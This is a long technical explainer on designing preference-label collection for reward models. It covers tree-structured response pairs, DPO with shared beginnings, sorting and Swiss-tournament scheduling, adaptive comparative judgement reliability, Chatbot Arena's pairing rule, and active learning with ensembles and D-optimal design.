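For a = 0.9, the ratio in the middle column is below 1, so the chain-based bound is smaller even in the case that should favour the tree. At this dataset size, the tree-based bound is smaller only if a is below about 0.64. With enough labels it would also be smaller for larger exponents, but for a = 0.9 the number of labels would need more than a quadrillion digits. The largest improvement Qiu and colleagues mention, log D / log log D, is the limit as a approaches 0, and it is about 4.3 for 20,000 labels.

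Constants could easily outweigh factors of this size. More importantly, all these expressions are upper bounds: the uncertainty is at most some multiple of the expression, but it could be much smaller. A tree-based dataset with a smaller upper bound could still leave a reward model more uncertain than a chain-based one, so the theory does not prove that either design is better.

Every label on a route adds noise. In proving the scarce-data result, Qiu and colleagues also omit this accumulated noise from the final expression for the tree. With 20,000 labels, it is about 4.3 times the variance of a single label, again ignoring constants. The factors in the middle column therefore apply in full only if the trips at the ends of a route are considerably more uncertain than that.

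It is also hard to tell which case describes a real task. Qiu and colleagues suggest that experiments could measure the structural function, but they did not measure it for any task they studied. The theory assumes a far larger tree than any they built. With 20,000 labels, the proof for scarce data requires between about 140 and 970 main branches, which means at least 20,000 responses to a single prompt. The trees in the experiments had at most eight responses per prompt.

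### Two different reasons to share a beginning

In the theory, fewer than 1% of randomly drawn pairs would come from the same main branch of a tree that large, so almost all the labels that connect the graph compare responses from different branches. The predicted advantage comes from drawing the compared responses from groups of similar responses, and it would hardly change if annotators never compared two responses from the same group.

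The more intuitive reason to compare responses that share a beginning is that the label then reflects the part where they differ. Suppose a recipe's score is the sum of a score for its ingredients and a score for its method, and one method is 0.5 points better than the other. If both recipes have the same ingredients, one label gives a Fisher information of 0.235 about the difference between the methods. If the recipe with the better method also has ingredients that are 4 points better, the annotator will choose it almost regardless of the method, and the Fisher information falls to 0.011, about 22 times less.

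This advantage depends on the independent beginnings differing a lot in quality. If two lists of ingredients are equally good, there is no benefit to sharing one by this calculation. When both responses share a list, the label also gives no information about the ingredients, so a reward model needs other pairs to learn about them. Random draws from a tree provide both types of pair, in proportions that depend on the tree's shape.

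Qiu and colleagues' theory cannot represent this argument because it treats a label as a numerical estimate of the score gap and assumes the noise in that estimate is the same whatever the size of the gap. They acknowledge that their model fits better when annotators grade the strength of their preference on a finer scale, but in their experiments the judge named the better response or declared a tie.

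### Experiments with GPT-4 as the annotator

Qiu and colleagues compared the designs on three tasks, using prompts from existing datasets:

- Conversation, with prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless responses.
- Summaries of dialogues, from DialogSum.
- School mathematics problems, from GSM-8K.

For each task, they built a chain-based and a tree-based dataset of about 20,000 pairs each. GPT-4 labelled all the pairs. They trained a reward model on each dataset, then used it to train a language model of about 7 billion parameters with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). GPT-4 then compared the resulting models' responses to new prompts.

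| Task | Chain-based model beats the starting model | Tree-based model beats the starting model | Tree-based model beats the chain-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 72% | 78% | 74% |
| Mathematics | 57% | 65% | 63% |
| Dialogue summaries | 58% | 66% | 58% |

The tree-based model won all three direct comparisons, with an average win rate of 65%. Its win rate was highest for conversation, arguably the most varied task, which fits the prediction about diverse contexts. But three tasks are too few to establish a pattern, and ranking the tasks by diversity is a guess without a measured structural function.

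The size of the advantage also depends on how we calculate it. Score gaps add under the Bradley-Terry model, so we can infer the tree's win rate over the chain from how each performed against the starting model. The inferred rate is about 58% for every task, which matches the direct result for summaries but is well below the 74% for conversation. This mismatch makes the 74% a less certain measure of how much the tree helped, although it could arise without any error, for example if GPT-4 applies different criteria when both responses come from trained models. The published results also give a single figure for each comparison, with no range across repeated training runs.

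Mathematics answers can be checked without relying on GPT-4's opinion. The starting model solved 36% of the test problems, the chain-based model 43% and the tree-based model 51%. Qiu and colleagues found that the chain-based dataset contained a slightly higher proportion of correct solutions, so better answers in the training data do not explain the tree-based model's advantage. They suggest that the tree-based reward model judges the steps of a solution more accurately. The results are consistent with this, but final accuracy does not show which steps the reward model scored correctly.

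Another experiment on conversation used best-of-N fine-tuning instead of PPO. The starting model generated N responses to each training prompt, the reward model picked the highest-scoring one, and the language model was trained on the chosen responses. As N rose from 4 to 512, results improved steadily with the tree-based reward model but hardly changed with the chain-based one. Picking the best of hundreds of responses requires a reward model to rank the top few correctly, so this suggests that the tree-based data helped the reward model make fine distinctions.

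Qiu and colleagues used the same procedure to test whether pairs should include unfinished responses, which stop at an inner node of the tree. In one dataset, half the pairs compared two complete responses, a quarter compared a complete response with an unfinished one, and a quarter compared two unfinished ones. Another dataset contained the three types in equal numbers. Both gave worse results than pairs of complete responses alone, possibly because the reward model scores complete responses in use, and comparing unfinished ones prepares it poorly for that. For an annotation programme, this means branching from shared beginnings but letting every response finish.

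Qiu and colleagues also trained reward models on 21,000, 42,000 and 85,000 tree-based pairs to see how the method scales, and the larger datasets gave better results. They did not include chain-based datasets of the same sizes, so this experiment does not test the most distinctive prediction of their theory, that chain-based data should catch up with tree-based data and overtake it as labels become plentiful.

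### What changed besides the tree

Qiu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the structure of the data, but they also changed the labelling procedure. For a chain-based pair, GPT-4 compared two whole responses to the prompt. For a tree-based pair, it received the prompt and the shared beginning as context, and compared only the remaining text. They did this to focus GPT-4 on the part that differed.

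This focus could improve the labels on its own. A judge that reads two long solutions with identical first steps might overweight those steps or miss a small error near the end. If presenting the shared text as context prevents such mistakes, part of the improvement comes from the labelling prompt. The change could only affect pairs that share some text, which make up 12 of the 28 possible pairs in a full tree.

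The two datasets also differed in sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Qiu and colleagues generated chain-based responses at a constant temperature of 1.2. For the trees, they started at 1.4 and lowered the temperature at each level, but raised it slightly when two sibling branches were becoming too similar. Tree-based responses therefore had more varied openings and more stable endings, which could affect the reward model whether or not the responses branched.

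Tree-based responses were also about 15% shorter than chain-based ones for conversation and 13% shorter for mathematics, but 16% longer for summaries. GPT-4's instructions were to watch for verbose or redundant responses and to avoid declaring ties where possible. Avoiding ties forces a choice on close pairs, which may add noise to either dataset.

A cleaner test would be to label the same tree-based dataset twice, once with the whole responses shown and once with the shared beginning given as context. The difference between the two reward models would show the effect of the labelling prompt. Comparing the version labelled from whole responses with a chain-based dataset of similar length and temperature would then show the effect of the tree structure.

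The result could change again with human annotators, who may skip repeated text without being told to, or find it tedious to choose between two nearly identical endings. Qiu and colleagues expect tree-based pairs to take less effort to annotate, because annotators can ignore the shared beginning. Without that beginning, the tree-based responses were 21% shorter on average than the chain-based ones. But annotators still need to read it once to understand the endings, so they would read only about 15% less text per pair. More than half of this reduction comes from the tree-based responses being shorter overall. For summaries, where the tree-based responses were longer, annotators would read about 8% more.

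### Shared beginnings in DPO

Qiu and colleagues expect their results to carry over to DPO, since it aims at the same optimum as RLHF with a reward model. They did not test this in their experiments, which used the tree-based data to train reward models. Research on DPO suggests that pairs that share a lot of text need extra care.

In DPO, a response's score depends on the probability the model gives to each successive token, or piece of text. The tokens of a shared beginning have the same probability in both responses, so they cancel when DPO subtracts one score from the other. The reward gap depends only on the endings:

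gap = (score of ending 1, given the prompt and beginning) − (score of ending 2, given the same text).

DPO therefore treats a pair of responses with a shared beginning exactly like an ordinary pair with a longer prompt. The label trains the model on how to continue the beginning but gives no direct signal about whether to write it.

*Marco-o1 v2* (2025), which trains reasoning models on tree-based data, describes shared beginnings as harmful and excludes their tokens from the loss. The standard DPO loss subtracts one response's score from the other's, which already cancels the shared tokens, so excluding them should make no difference apart from rounding. It could matter in variants of DPO where the tokens do not cancel, such as those that divide each response's score by its length and so give the same beginning less weight in a longer response.

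*TPO* (2024) reports that DPO produces smaller reward gaps when long chains of reasoning have parts in common. We would expect this if only a few tokens near the end contribute to the gap. *TPO* proposes learning from the whole preference tree, with graded rewards for its responses, and reports that this method consistently outperforms DPO on problems like those in training.

DPO can also make the preferred response less likely. The loss falls whenever the gap widens, even if both responses become less likely. Suppose training reduces the log-probability of the preferred response by 1 and that of the rejected response by 3. The gap widens by 2, but the model is now 37% as likely to write the preferred response as before. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a Polish language model, warns that this is most likely when the two responses differ very little. Its developers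 used DPO-Positive, a variant that penalises the model if the preferred response becomes less likely than under the reference model. A programme that plans to use tree-based pairs for DPO should therefore track the probability of the preferred responses during training, as well as the gap.

Branching can still produce many more pairs from the same material. *Playpen* (2025) trains language models through dialogue games, where the outcome of a game can replace an annotator's label. Pairing whole successful dialogues with unsuccessful ones from the same starting position gave about 10,000 pairs, while pairing alternative turns that followed the same conversation history gave about 86,000. Many of the 86,000 pairs come from the same few dialogues and their labels may overlap, so the larger set does not necessarily contain 8.6 times as much information.

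Ordinary chatbot use also produces trees. Qiu and colleagues point out that several companies' chat interfaces let users edit an earlier message and start a new branch. The researchers hope to collect comparisons between responses anywhere in the resulting tree. But responses to the original and edited messages answer different prompts, so comparing them raises the same difficulties as the cross-prompt pairs in the previous section. Regenerating a response to an unchanged message avoids this problem, and the user's choice of which version to continue from could serve as a rough preference label.

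## Scheduling comparisons as results come in: sorting, tournaments and next-pair rules

When a programme has a fixed set of responses to rank, it can often save labels by using earlier answers to choose later pairs, rather than fixing every pair in advance. It can then skip pairs whose results the earlier answers already imply.

Sorting theory limits how many comparisons scheduling can save. There are n! = 1 × 2 × ... × n possible orders for n responses, and in the worst case each answer rules out no more than half of the orders that remain. A method that always finds the right order therefore needs at least log₂(n!) error-free answers in the worst case. Eight responses have 40,320 possible orders, and log₂(40,320) is about 15.3, so the minimum is 16 answers.

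| Responses | All pairs | Minimum number of error-free answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 8 | 28 | 16 |
| 16 | 120 | 45 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 525 |

Ordinary sorting algorithms come close to the minimum number of comparisons. Merge sort ranks eight responses in at most 17. It sorts them in pairs (4 comparisons), merges the pairs into fours (up to 6), and merges the fours into a full ranking (up to 7). Choosing pairs at random is much less efficient. Maystre and Grossglauser (2015) note in *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning* that the number of random comparisons needed to recover a ranking of n responses grows with n², even without errors. Two responses that are next to each other in the true order have the same result against every other response, so only a direct comparison can show which ranks higher.

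The table also shows that scheduling saves at most one label in six when a prompt has four responses. With the usual two, it saves none because there is only one pair to compare.

### What a wrong answer does to a sort

Annotators make mistakes, and a sorting algorithm relies on each answer to infer the order of pairs that nobody compares. Quicksort, which Maystre and Grossglauser analyse, picks one response at random as a pivot and compares every other response with it. It then splits the others into a better group and a worse group, and repeats the procedure within each.

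Suppose the true order of eight responses is A to H, with A the best. Quicksort picks D as the first pivot, and an annotator wrongly prefers D to A. A joins E, F, G and H in the worse group, so Quicksort never compares it with B or C. If every later answer is right, the final ranking is B, C, D, A, E, F, G, H. A has dropped three places, and B, C and D have each risen by one, for a total displacement of six places.

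Maystre and Grossglauser prove that the total displacement is at most twice the sum of the rank distances in the wrong answers, which here is 2 × 3 = 6. Wrong answers about responses far apart in the ranking can add the most displacement, but they are the rarest. If neighbours in the ranking are 1 point apart, the Bradley-Terry model predicts a wrong answer 27% of the time for neighbours and 5% of the time for A and D. When scores are spread evenly on average, the total displacement after one run grows in proportion to the number of responses. No method that compares each pair at most once can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

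Repeating the sort corrects many of the errors. Each run picks new pivots, so A will probably be compared with B or C in a later run, and those labels provide evidence against the original mistake. Maystre and Grossglauser recommend sorting until the annotation budget runs out, discarding the resulting rankings, and fitting Bradley-Terry scores to all the labels together.

They tested this on a survey in which 5,000 people each ranked 10 types of sushi out of 100. They broke the rankings into 225,000 pairwise results and drew a recorded answer from these whenever a method chose a pair. After one complete sort, which took slightly under 1,000 comparisons, repeated sorting ranked the sushi as accurately as two methods based on information gain, and all three did noticeably better than random pairs. Choosing 10,000 pairs took a fraction of a second with sorting and several hours with the other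 two, although computers are faster now.

On the sushi data, the simplest next-pair rule, which always picks the two items with the closest estimated scores, also got worse with more comparisons because it kept returning to a few pairs that were hard to separate. In a larger test with 6,120 animated images, a version that needed less computation compared each image with its two nearest neighbours. After a million comparisons, it had more than five times the displacement of random pairs. The scores in this test came from people's votes on which image better expressed happiness, but a formula generated the labels. On the same images, merge sort needed about half as many comparisons as random selection to reach a given accuracy.

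### Swiss tournaments

A Swiss tournament, a format from chess, schedules comparisons in rounds. In each round, annotators compare every response once, against an opponent with the same or a similar number of wins. With eight responses, it runs as follows:

1. The first round pairs the responses at random. Four now have one win and four have none.
2. Winners meet winners and losers meet losers. Two responses now have two wins, four have one and two have none.
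3. Responses with equal records meet again. One now has three wins, three have two, three have one and one has none.

If all 12 answers are right, the response with three wins is the best and the one with none is the worst. The order of the six in between remains unsettled, since a full ranking takes at least 16 answers. All four comparisons in a round can go to annotators at once, which is an advantage over most sorting algorithms.

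In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) simulated Swiss tournaments for collecting RLHF labels. They gave each of 100 items a true value, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 200. A formula then produced the judgements, including ties. Items of equal value tied a third of the time, and ties became rarer as the difference in value grew.

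Their preferred method, Swiss InfoGain, starts with a random round. After every round, it updates each item's rating as in chess, by adding a constant times the difference between the actual and expected results. It uses the ratings to calculate p for each possible pair and favours the pairs with the highest p(1 − p), even if the two items have different win records. The main baseline fitted Bradley-Terry scores to random pairs. Another counted wins after comparing all 4,950 pairs. The measure of success was the correlation between estimated and true values.

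In the first experiment, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos report that Swiss InfoGain beat the all-pairs method, which had a correlation of about 0.96, with one-ninth as many comparisons. In the second, they varied the budget from 500 to 20,000 comparisons. All-pairs counting needed more than 15,000 comparisons to clearly overtake Swiss InfoGain, and random pairs needed more than 17,500. From these figures, they claim that Swiss InfoGain needs 83% fewer comparisons than all-pairs counting and 86% fewer than random pairs.

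The reported number of pairs that Swiss InfoGain compares differs between the two experiments. In the first, the stated budget is around 550 pairs for all methods except the all-pairs ones, which gives the factor of nine. In the second, Swiss InfoGain uses just under 2,500 pairs on average, which gives the 83% and 86%. At 2,500 pairs, it makes half as many comparisons as a single pass through all pairs.

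A rough calculation suggests that the larger number is more likely. The paper says that a 400-point advantage gives about a 90% chance of winning. On that scale, even if every label had the maximum Fisher information, the correlation could reach just under 0.9 with 550 labels and about 0.97 with 2,500. However, the printed formula gives a 73% chance for the same advantage, so the amount of noise in the simulated labels is also uncertain.

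The claimed savings are larger than better pairing alone should produce. With true values spread this widely, labels on random pairs are roughly two-thirds as informative as labels on near-ties, so perfect pairing would save only about a third of the labels if both methods fitted their scores equally well. Some of the difference may come from a poorly fitted baseline, because the printed procedure takes only 20 small steps of gradient descent, too few for the scores to converge when labels are scarce.

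The name Swiss InfoGain is also misleading, because p(1 − p) measures only how uncertain the outcome is, not how precisely earlier labels have already established the gap. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos describe p(1 − p) as an approximation to information gain. They also say that the method discards uninformative pairs, but the printed algorithm has no such step and, followed literally, would compare every pair in every round. Anyone trying the method should start from the published code and count the labels themselves.

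Quicksort did poorly in the same simulation, and the paper omits its results. This does not contradict the sushi experiment, because the two studies calculated scores differently. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos assigned points after each sort, whereas Maystre and Grossglauser discarded the sorted rankings and fitted scores to the individual answers.

### Choosing a batch with a spanning tree

Li, Mantiuk and colleagues (2018), in *Hybrid-MST*, use the full information gain for each pair's score gap, and they select many pairs at once. Taking the pairs with the highest gains could fill a batch with near-duplicates, so their method requires each batch to connect all the responses:

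1. Fit Bradley-Terry scores to the labels so far, which gives an estimated gap and a variance for every pair.
2. Calculate the information gain of one more label on each pair.
3. Start from any response and add the pair with the highest gain that links it to another. Keep adding the highest-gain pair that brings in a new response, until all n are connected.
4. Send the resulting n − 1 pairs to annotators together, then refit the scores.

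The third step builds a minimum spanning tree of comparisons, where each edge's length is 1 divided by its information gain. No other spanning tree has a higher total gain. A single tree has no loops, so it cannot reveal circular preferences. But labeling a pair reduces the gain from comparing it again, so successive trees tend to differ and their combined graph develops loops.

The method is a hybrid that picks the single pair with the highest gain each time until it has collected n(n − 1)/2 labels, enough to cover every pair once, and then uses trees. In preliminary simulations with 10 to 40 items, the single-pair rule generally did better before that point and the tree did better afterwards, especially when annotators made many errors.

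In a further simulation, the labels for pairs drawn from 60 items came from a formula, with 10% of the votes reversed. Hybrid-MST was as accurate as having 15 simulated annotators each compare every pair, and it used 75% to 77% fewer labels. That saving is much larger than the one-third estimated above, but the items were also much easier to separate. Their scores ranged from 1 to 5, while the noise in a judgement had a standard deviation of at most 0.7, so many of the labels collected by comparing every pair were predictable.

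Li and colleagues also replayed judgements people had already made about distorted videos and images. The video data contained 38,400 comparisons from 209 annotators, and the image data contained 43,266 from 328. Each set to be ranked contained 16 distorted versions of one original. The items had no true scores, so the researchers measured how closely each method's scores matched those fitted to all the annotators' answers.

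Hybrid-MST estimated the scores more accurately than two earlier adaptive methods, Crowd-BT and Hodge-active. Hodge-active ranked the items slightly better when the number of comparisons was below two or three times the number of possible pairs, so it may suit a programme that has a small budget and needs only a ranking. Both datasets concern visible defects such as those caused by compression, and people probably agree more about these than about prose.

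### When adaptive pairing makes scores look too reliable

Examiners have for years graded essays using adaptive comparative judgement, in which teachers compare two essays at a time and software pairs essays that earlier results suggest are similar in quality. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reported a reliability of 0.97 for 564 geography essays judged by 23 teachers and examiners, where 1 means that the scores contain no measurement error.

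Tom Bramley, a researcher at Cambridge Assessment, suspected that the pairing method itself was producing such high figures. His simulations, published in 2015 as *The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment*, convinced him that it was. The usual statistic is scale separation reliability:

1 − (average squared standard error of the scores) / (variance of the estimated scores).

Anything that spreads out the estimated scores raises this number, even if the spread is accidental. Suppose eight responses are equally good and annotators choose between them at random. After the first round of a Swiss tournament, four responses have a win by luck. The second round pairs winners with winners and losers with losers, so the only labels comparing the two groups are the four from the first round, which all favour the winners. The Bradley-Terry fit then pushes the groups as far apart as its settings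 allow. If the second round had used random pairs, about half would have matched a winner with a loser, and some of those results would probably have narrowed the gap.

RM Compare's *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar*, from a company that sells comparative judgement software, calls the problem in Bramley's simulations "spurious separation". It was worst when the pairing was strongly adaptive and each essay had very few comparisons. Preference data often has few comparisons per response too. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) adds that assessment programmes use reliability figures to decide how many comparisons to collect, so an inflated figure could lead them to stop too early.

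Vitello and Bramley (2017) continued this line of work in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*. According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, the concern led Digital Assess to make its scheduling less adaptive and No More Marking, which runs the largest platform, to stop investigating an adaptive scheme of its own. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* describes the dispute and the software team's modified algorithm.

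Another remedy is to measure reliability differently. Kinnear, Jones and Davies, in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, describe a second common estimate, split-halves reliability, which correlates scores from two separate groups of judges. With adaptive pairing, each group would need its own schedule, because a shared one could let the same chance early results affect both sets of scores. A simpler check is to leave some randomly chosen pairs out of the fit and see how well the scores predict their labels.

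Adaptive pairing can distort scores even when labels are plentiful. If preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the fitted scores depend on which pairs annotators see most often, so two schedules can produce different rankings from the same preferences. The standard correction divides each label's weight by the probability that the schedule would choose its pair. For example, a label gets a weight of 50 if its pair had a 2% chance of selection, and 5 if the chance was 20%.

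Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, tested this correction on a ranking of ten language models, using a reward model to simulate the human votes. Without the weights, 90% confidence intervals contained the true values less often as the pairing became more adaptive, but the weights kept the rate at about 90% throughout. With 10,000 votes per trial, an adaptive schedule that focused on models that might be the best correctly certified the top model in 52% of trials, compared with 38% for random pairs.

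The weights are defined only if every pair has some chance of being selected. A sort or a strict Swiss tournament leaves many pairs with no chance once the early results are in, so a programme using this correction must choose a share of its pairs at random. Sargent and colleagues chose 10% of pairs at random in most of their tests. Their guarantees apply to large samples, so weighting would not fix the problem in a set of essays with only a handful of judgements each.

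### Chatbot Arena's pairing rule

The best-known ranking of language models by human votes began as Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Visitors type a prompt, read responses from two anonymous models and vote. The site ranks models, and each vote uses new responses, but it faces the same scheduling problem. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a rule that chooses each pair of models with a probability proportional to

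√(variance / n) − √(variance / (n + 1)),

where n is the number of votes the pair already has. This is roughly how much one more vote would narrow the confidence interval for the pair's win rate. If the variance is p(1 − p), as in the version that Sargent and colleagues tested, the number of votes matters far more than how close the contest is. A pair with 100 votes is about 31 times as likely to come up as an equally close pair with 1,000. A pair that splits 90/10 is only 40% less likely to come up than one that splits 50/50 with the same number of votes. The rule therefore spreads votes almost evenly, and in the simulations by Sargent and colleagues it was the one adaptive schedule under which methods that use human votes worked without the weights.

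The number of votes saved depended on what the site wanted to estimate. The developers fitted scores to 213,576 real votes and then simulated new votes from those scores. To estimate the win rate for every pair to a given precision, the rule needed 4,400 votes and random pairing needed 6,800, a saving of 35%. To estimate the models' overall scores, the rule needed 16,400 votes and random pairing needed 17,200, a saving of 5%.

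Arena's published policy no longer mentions this formula. According to the current version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a public model's chance of selection is "typically uniform", with adjustments for the integrity of the leaderboard and for user experience. The version dated 30 April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), gave more frequent sampling of new and leading models as an example of these adjustments, but the current version omits it. Arena has also said, in reply to critics, that it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience. It reweights votes when it calculates scores, and says that this keeps the scores unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities.

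Even with so many votes, the order of closely matched models remains uncertain. Sargent and colleagues cite an October 2026 snapshot of Arena's mathematics leaderboard in which the top model's plausible ranks ran from 1 to 29.

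## Choosing the pairs on which the reward model is most uncertain

Sorting and tournaments save labels when there are many responses to rank against one another. Reward model training usually involves thousands of prompts with only a few responses each, so the order of comparisons within a prompt hardly matters. The choice of which prompts and pairs to label matters more. Active learning selects them in rounds, using the current reward model to predict which labels would improve it most.

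Active learning helps most when unlabelled pairs are plentiful and repetitive but labels are expensive. Suppose the reward model for a medical assistant needs 500 labels to capture how much doctors value a warning about drug interactions, and the two responses differ in this respect in only 5% of the available pairs. Doctors would have to label about 10,000 randomly selected pairs to provide those 500 labels, but only 500 pairs if a rule could identify the relevant ones. This twentyfold saving is an upper limit, since labels on the other pairs are useful too and no rule identifies the relevant ones perfectly. But each label may require expert knowledge in work such as medical assistance, an example from *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment* (Zhao and Jun, 2026), so even a much smaller saving would be worthwhile.

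### The active-learning loop

Most versions of active learning repeat the same steps:

1. The current language model writes two or more responses to each prompt in a random sample.
2. The reward model estimates the gap for each pair, along with the uncertainty of that estimate.
3. A selection rule picks a batch of pairs.
4. Annotators label the batch.
5. The developer retrains the reward model on all the labels so far and returns to the first step, until the annotation budget runs out.

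Shen and colleagues drew 500 prompts per round from a dataset with ten responses to each, which gives 22,500 possible pairs. They kept 20,000 of these as candidates and labelled between 125 and 1,000 of them, or 0.6% to 5%.

With smaller batches, each choice can draw on more recent labels. Collecting 10,000 labels takes 80 rounds in batches of 125, but ten in batches of 1,000. Shen and colleagues' reward model is a small network that takes a few minutes to retrain on 10,000 labels, so 80 rounds would be practical. Their two best selection rules did better with smaller batches, while the other rules showed no clear trend. In a real programme, annotators might have nothing to do between batches, which limits how small the batches can be.

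### Disagreement among several reward models

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used an early version of this loop in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games, using people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. To estimate uncertainty, they trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different random resample of the labels. They generated ten candidate pairs for every pair they showed an annotator, and picked those on which the models' predictions varied most.

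Christiano and colleagues then tested this rule against random selection. A program labeled each pair by always choosing the clip with the higher true reward. Each robot task used 700 labels and each Atari game about 5,500. They found that choosing pairs by disagreement made performance worse in some tasks, and they call the rule "a crude approximation". They write that a rule would ideally estimate how valuable each answer is expected to be. Because the simulated labels contained no errors, the test could not show whether the rule wastes human labels on pairs that people find hard to judge.

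Another of their tests supports the first step of the loop, generating new candidates throughout training. When they collected all the labels at the start, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on indefinitely. If none of the early clips showed this later behaviour, no selection rule could have fixed the problem by choosing better among them.

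*Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) measures disagreement by a vote among the reward models. If a share q of the models prefers the first clip, the disagreement is q(1 − q). With three models, this is 0 when they all agree and 0.22 when they split two to one, so the rule can only sort thousands of candidate pairs into two groups.

Voting also ignores how confident each model is. Suppose half of a larger ensemble predicts a 51% chance that the first response wins and the other half predicts 49%. Disagreement reaches its maximum of 0.25, but the information gain from a label is only 0.0003 bits. If half predict 95% and half predict 55%, the vote is unanimous and disagreement is zero, but the information gain is 0.17 bits. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* also considers selecting pairs by information gain, which the same ensemble can approximate.

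A small ensemble can give a very poor estimate of uncertainty. Suppose 80% of the reward models that fit the labels collected so far would score the first response higher. Three models drawn at random from these would all agree 52% of the time, and the rule would then treat the pair as settled. Ten models would all agree only 11% of the time. Real ensembles probably agree more often than this, because their members share an architecture and many labels.

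The ensemble also needs enough labels before its disagreement is useful for choosing pairs. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) compared selection by disagreement with random selection on a simulated running robot, starting with 25, 50 or 100 labels. Selection by disagreement did better in every case, with the largest advantage at 50. The paper suggests that 25 labels were too few to train a useful ensemble and that 100 were enough to train a good reward model without active selection. Uncertainty estimates may therefore be least reliable early in data collection, when the reward model has the most room to improve.

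Other results from simulated control tasks are mixed. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), selecting by disagreement helped in some tasks, particularly opening a drawer, and made no difference in others. In *LEMUR* (2026), choosing the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than needed brought a modest gain over random selection. In that study, the amount of behaviour each comparison covered mattered more than which segments it compared. A random sample may quickly cover a simulated robot's main movements, so these tasks may understate the benefit of choosing uncertain pairs for a large pool of prompts with rare but important differences.

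### D-optimal design

Experimental design offers a way to estimate uncertainty without an ensemble. If the score is a weighted sum of features, we can add up the Fisher information from all the labels. With z as the difference between the two responses' features, the total is

M = sum over labelled pairs of p(1 − p)zzᵀ.

D-optimal design chooses the pairs that maximise the determinant of M. A larger determinant means a smaller joint confidence region for the feature weights, as *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains.

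In a simple example, a reward model has two unknown weights, one for warmth and one for citing sources. Annotators have labelled eleven near-ties. In ten, the responses differ only in warmth, and in the other they differ only in their use of sources, always by one unit. If each near-tie label counts as one unit of information, the determinant is 10 × 1 = 10. The table shows the effect of one more label.

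| Next pair | Information about warmth | Information about sources | Determinant | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie that differs in warmth | 11 | 1 | 11 | 10% |
| Near-tie that differs in sources | 10 | 2 | 20 | 100% |
| Gap of 4 points, differs in sources | 10 | 1.07 | 10.7 | 7% |

In the last pair, one response also answers the wrong question, and the reward model already has an accurate estimate of how much that lowers its score. The annotator's choice is so predictable that the label provides only 7% as much information about sources as a near-tie would. A label on warmth would be slightly more useful, even though ten labels already cover it.

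The relative increase in the determinant always equals p(1 − p) × v, where v is the variance of the estimated gap for that pair. Here v is 0.4 for a difference in warmth and 4 for a difference in sources. The approximate formula for information gain in the first section multiplies the same two quantities. So when the score is linear and the remaining uncertainty is roughly normal, choosing pairs one at a time by D-optimality gives nearly the same pairs as choosing them by information gain.

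D-optimal design can favour pairs with a moderate reward gap over near-ties. If pairs differ only in their use of sources, a larger difference gives more information about the weight on source use, in proportion to its square, but it also widens the gap and makes the answer more predictable. Information peaks at a gap of about 2.4 points, where 92% of annotators prefer the better response. A gap of 1 point gives 45% as much information, and a gap of 4 points gives 64%. This is why Shen and colleagues advise keeping the gaps moderate.

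Other designs summarise the uncertainty differently. A-optimal design minimises the sum of the variances of the weights, while G-optimal design minimises the largest variance of any gap that the reward model will have to predict. Both would also choose the near-tie about sources in this example. Shen and colleagues prefer D-optimal design because A-optimal design requires inverting M, and G-optimal design requires specifying in advance which responses the model will score.

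Some versions leave out p(1 − p) and select pairs only for varied feature differences. They would score the 4-point pair as highly as the near-tie about sources. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* criticises these designs because they rely on a linear approximation of how people choose, so their selections may not be optimal. Its own method selects an annotator along with each conversation.

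### Near-copies within a batch

The example above shows how near-copies can make a batch less informative. Each near-tie about sources would double the determinant if it were the only pair labeled, so a rule that scored pairs one by one would use all 20 labels in a batch on sources. But the second of these labels would raise the determinant by only 50%, and the twentieth by 5%, for a final determinant of 10 × 21 = 210. Using 15 labels on sources and five on warmth would give 16 × 15 = 240.

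Comparing every possible batch is infeasible because the number of ways to choose 125 pairs from 20,000 has more than 300 digits. Shen and colleagues use an approximation that starts from the whole pool and calculates, for each pair, how much the determinant would change if that pair counted slightly less. They then select the pairs with the largest effect. Near-copies reduce one another's effect because each adds little when the others are in the pool. However, the method does not compare the selected pairs with one another, so it could still select two copies of an unusual pair.

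Melo and colleagues address the same problem with a Bayesian method that spreads the chosen prompts more widely. However, varied prompts can still produce similar comparisons. A hundred unrelated prompts could all produce pairs that differ mainly in length, and the labels would mostly show how annotators feel about length. D-optimal design instead selects for variety in the differences between the responses.

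### Testing the rules with reward models as annotators

Shen and colleagues tested eight selection rules on responses from three language models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters. The prompts came from Anthropic's datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness, and existing reward models provided the labels. The new reward model took a numerical representation of each prompt and response as its input. Its score was linear in the output of its last hidden layer, though not in the input, so the team applied D-optimal design to that layer's output.

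After each round, the new reward model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt and picked the best. D-optimal design and a variant that adds the information from past labels gave better rankings and picks than the other rules, and their results varied less across five runs. The other rules included choosing the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes, choosing those with the largest predicted gaps, and a batch version of information gain. Shen and colleagues suggest that the information-gain method was less stable because it depends on assumptions about the uncertainty in every layer of the network, whereas their method fits the earlier layers to the data.

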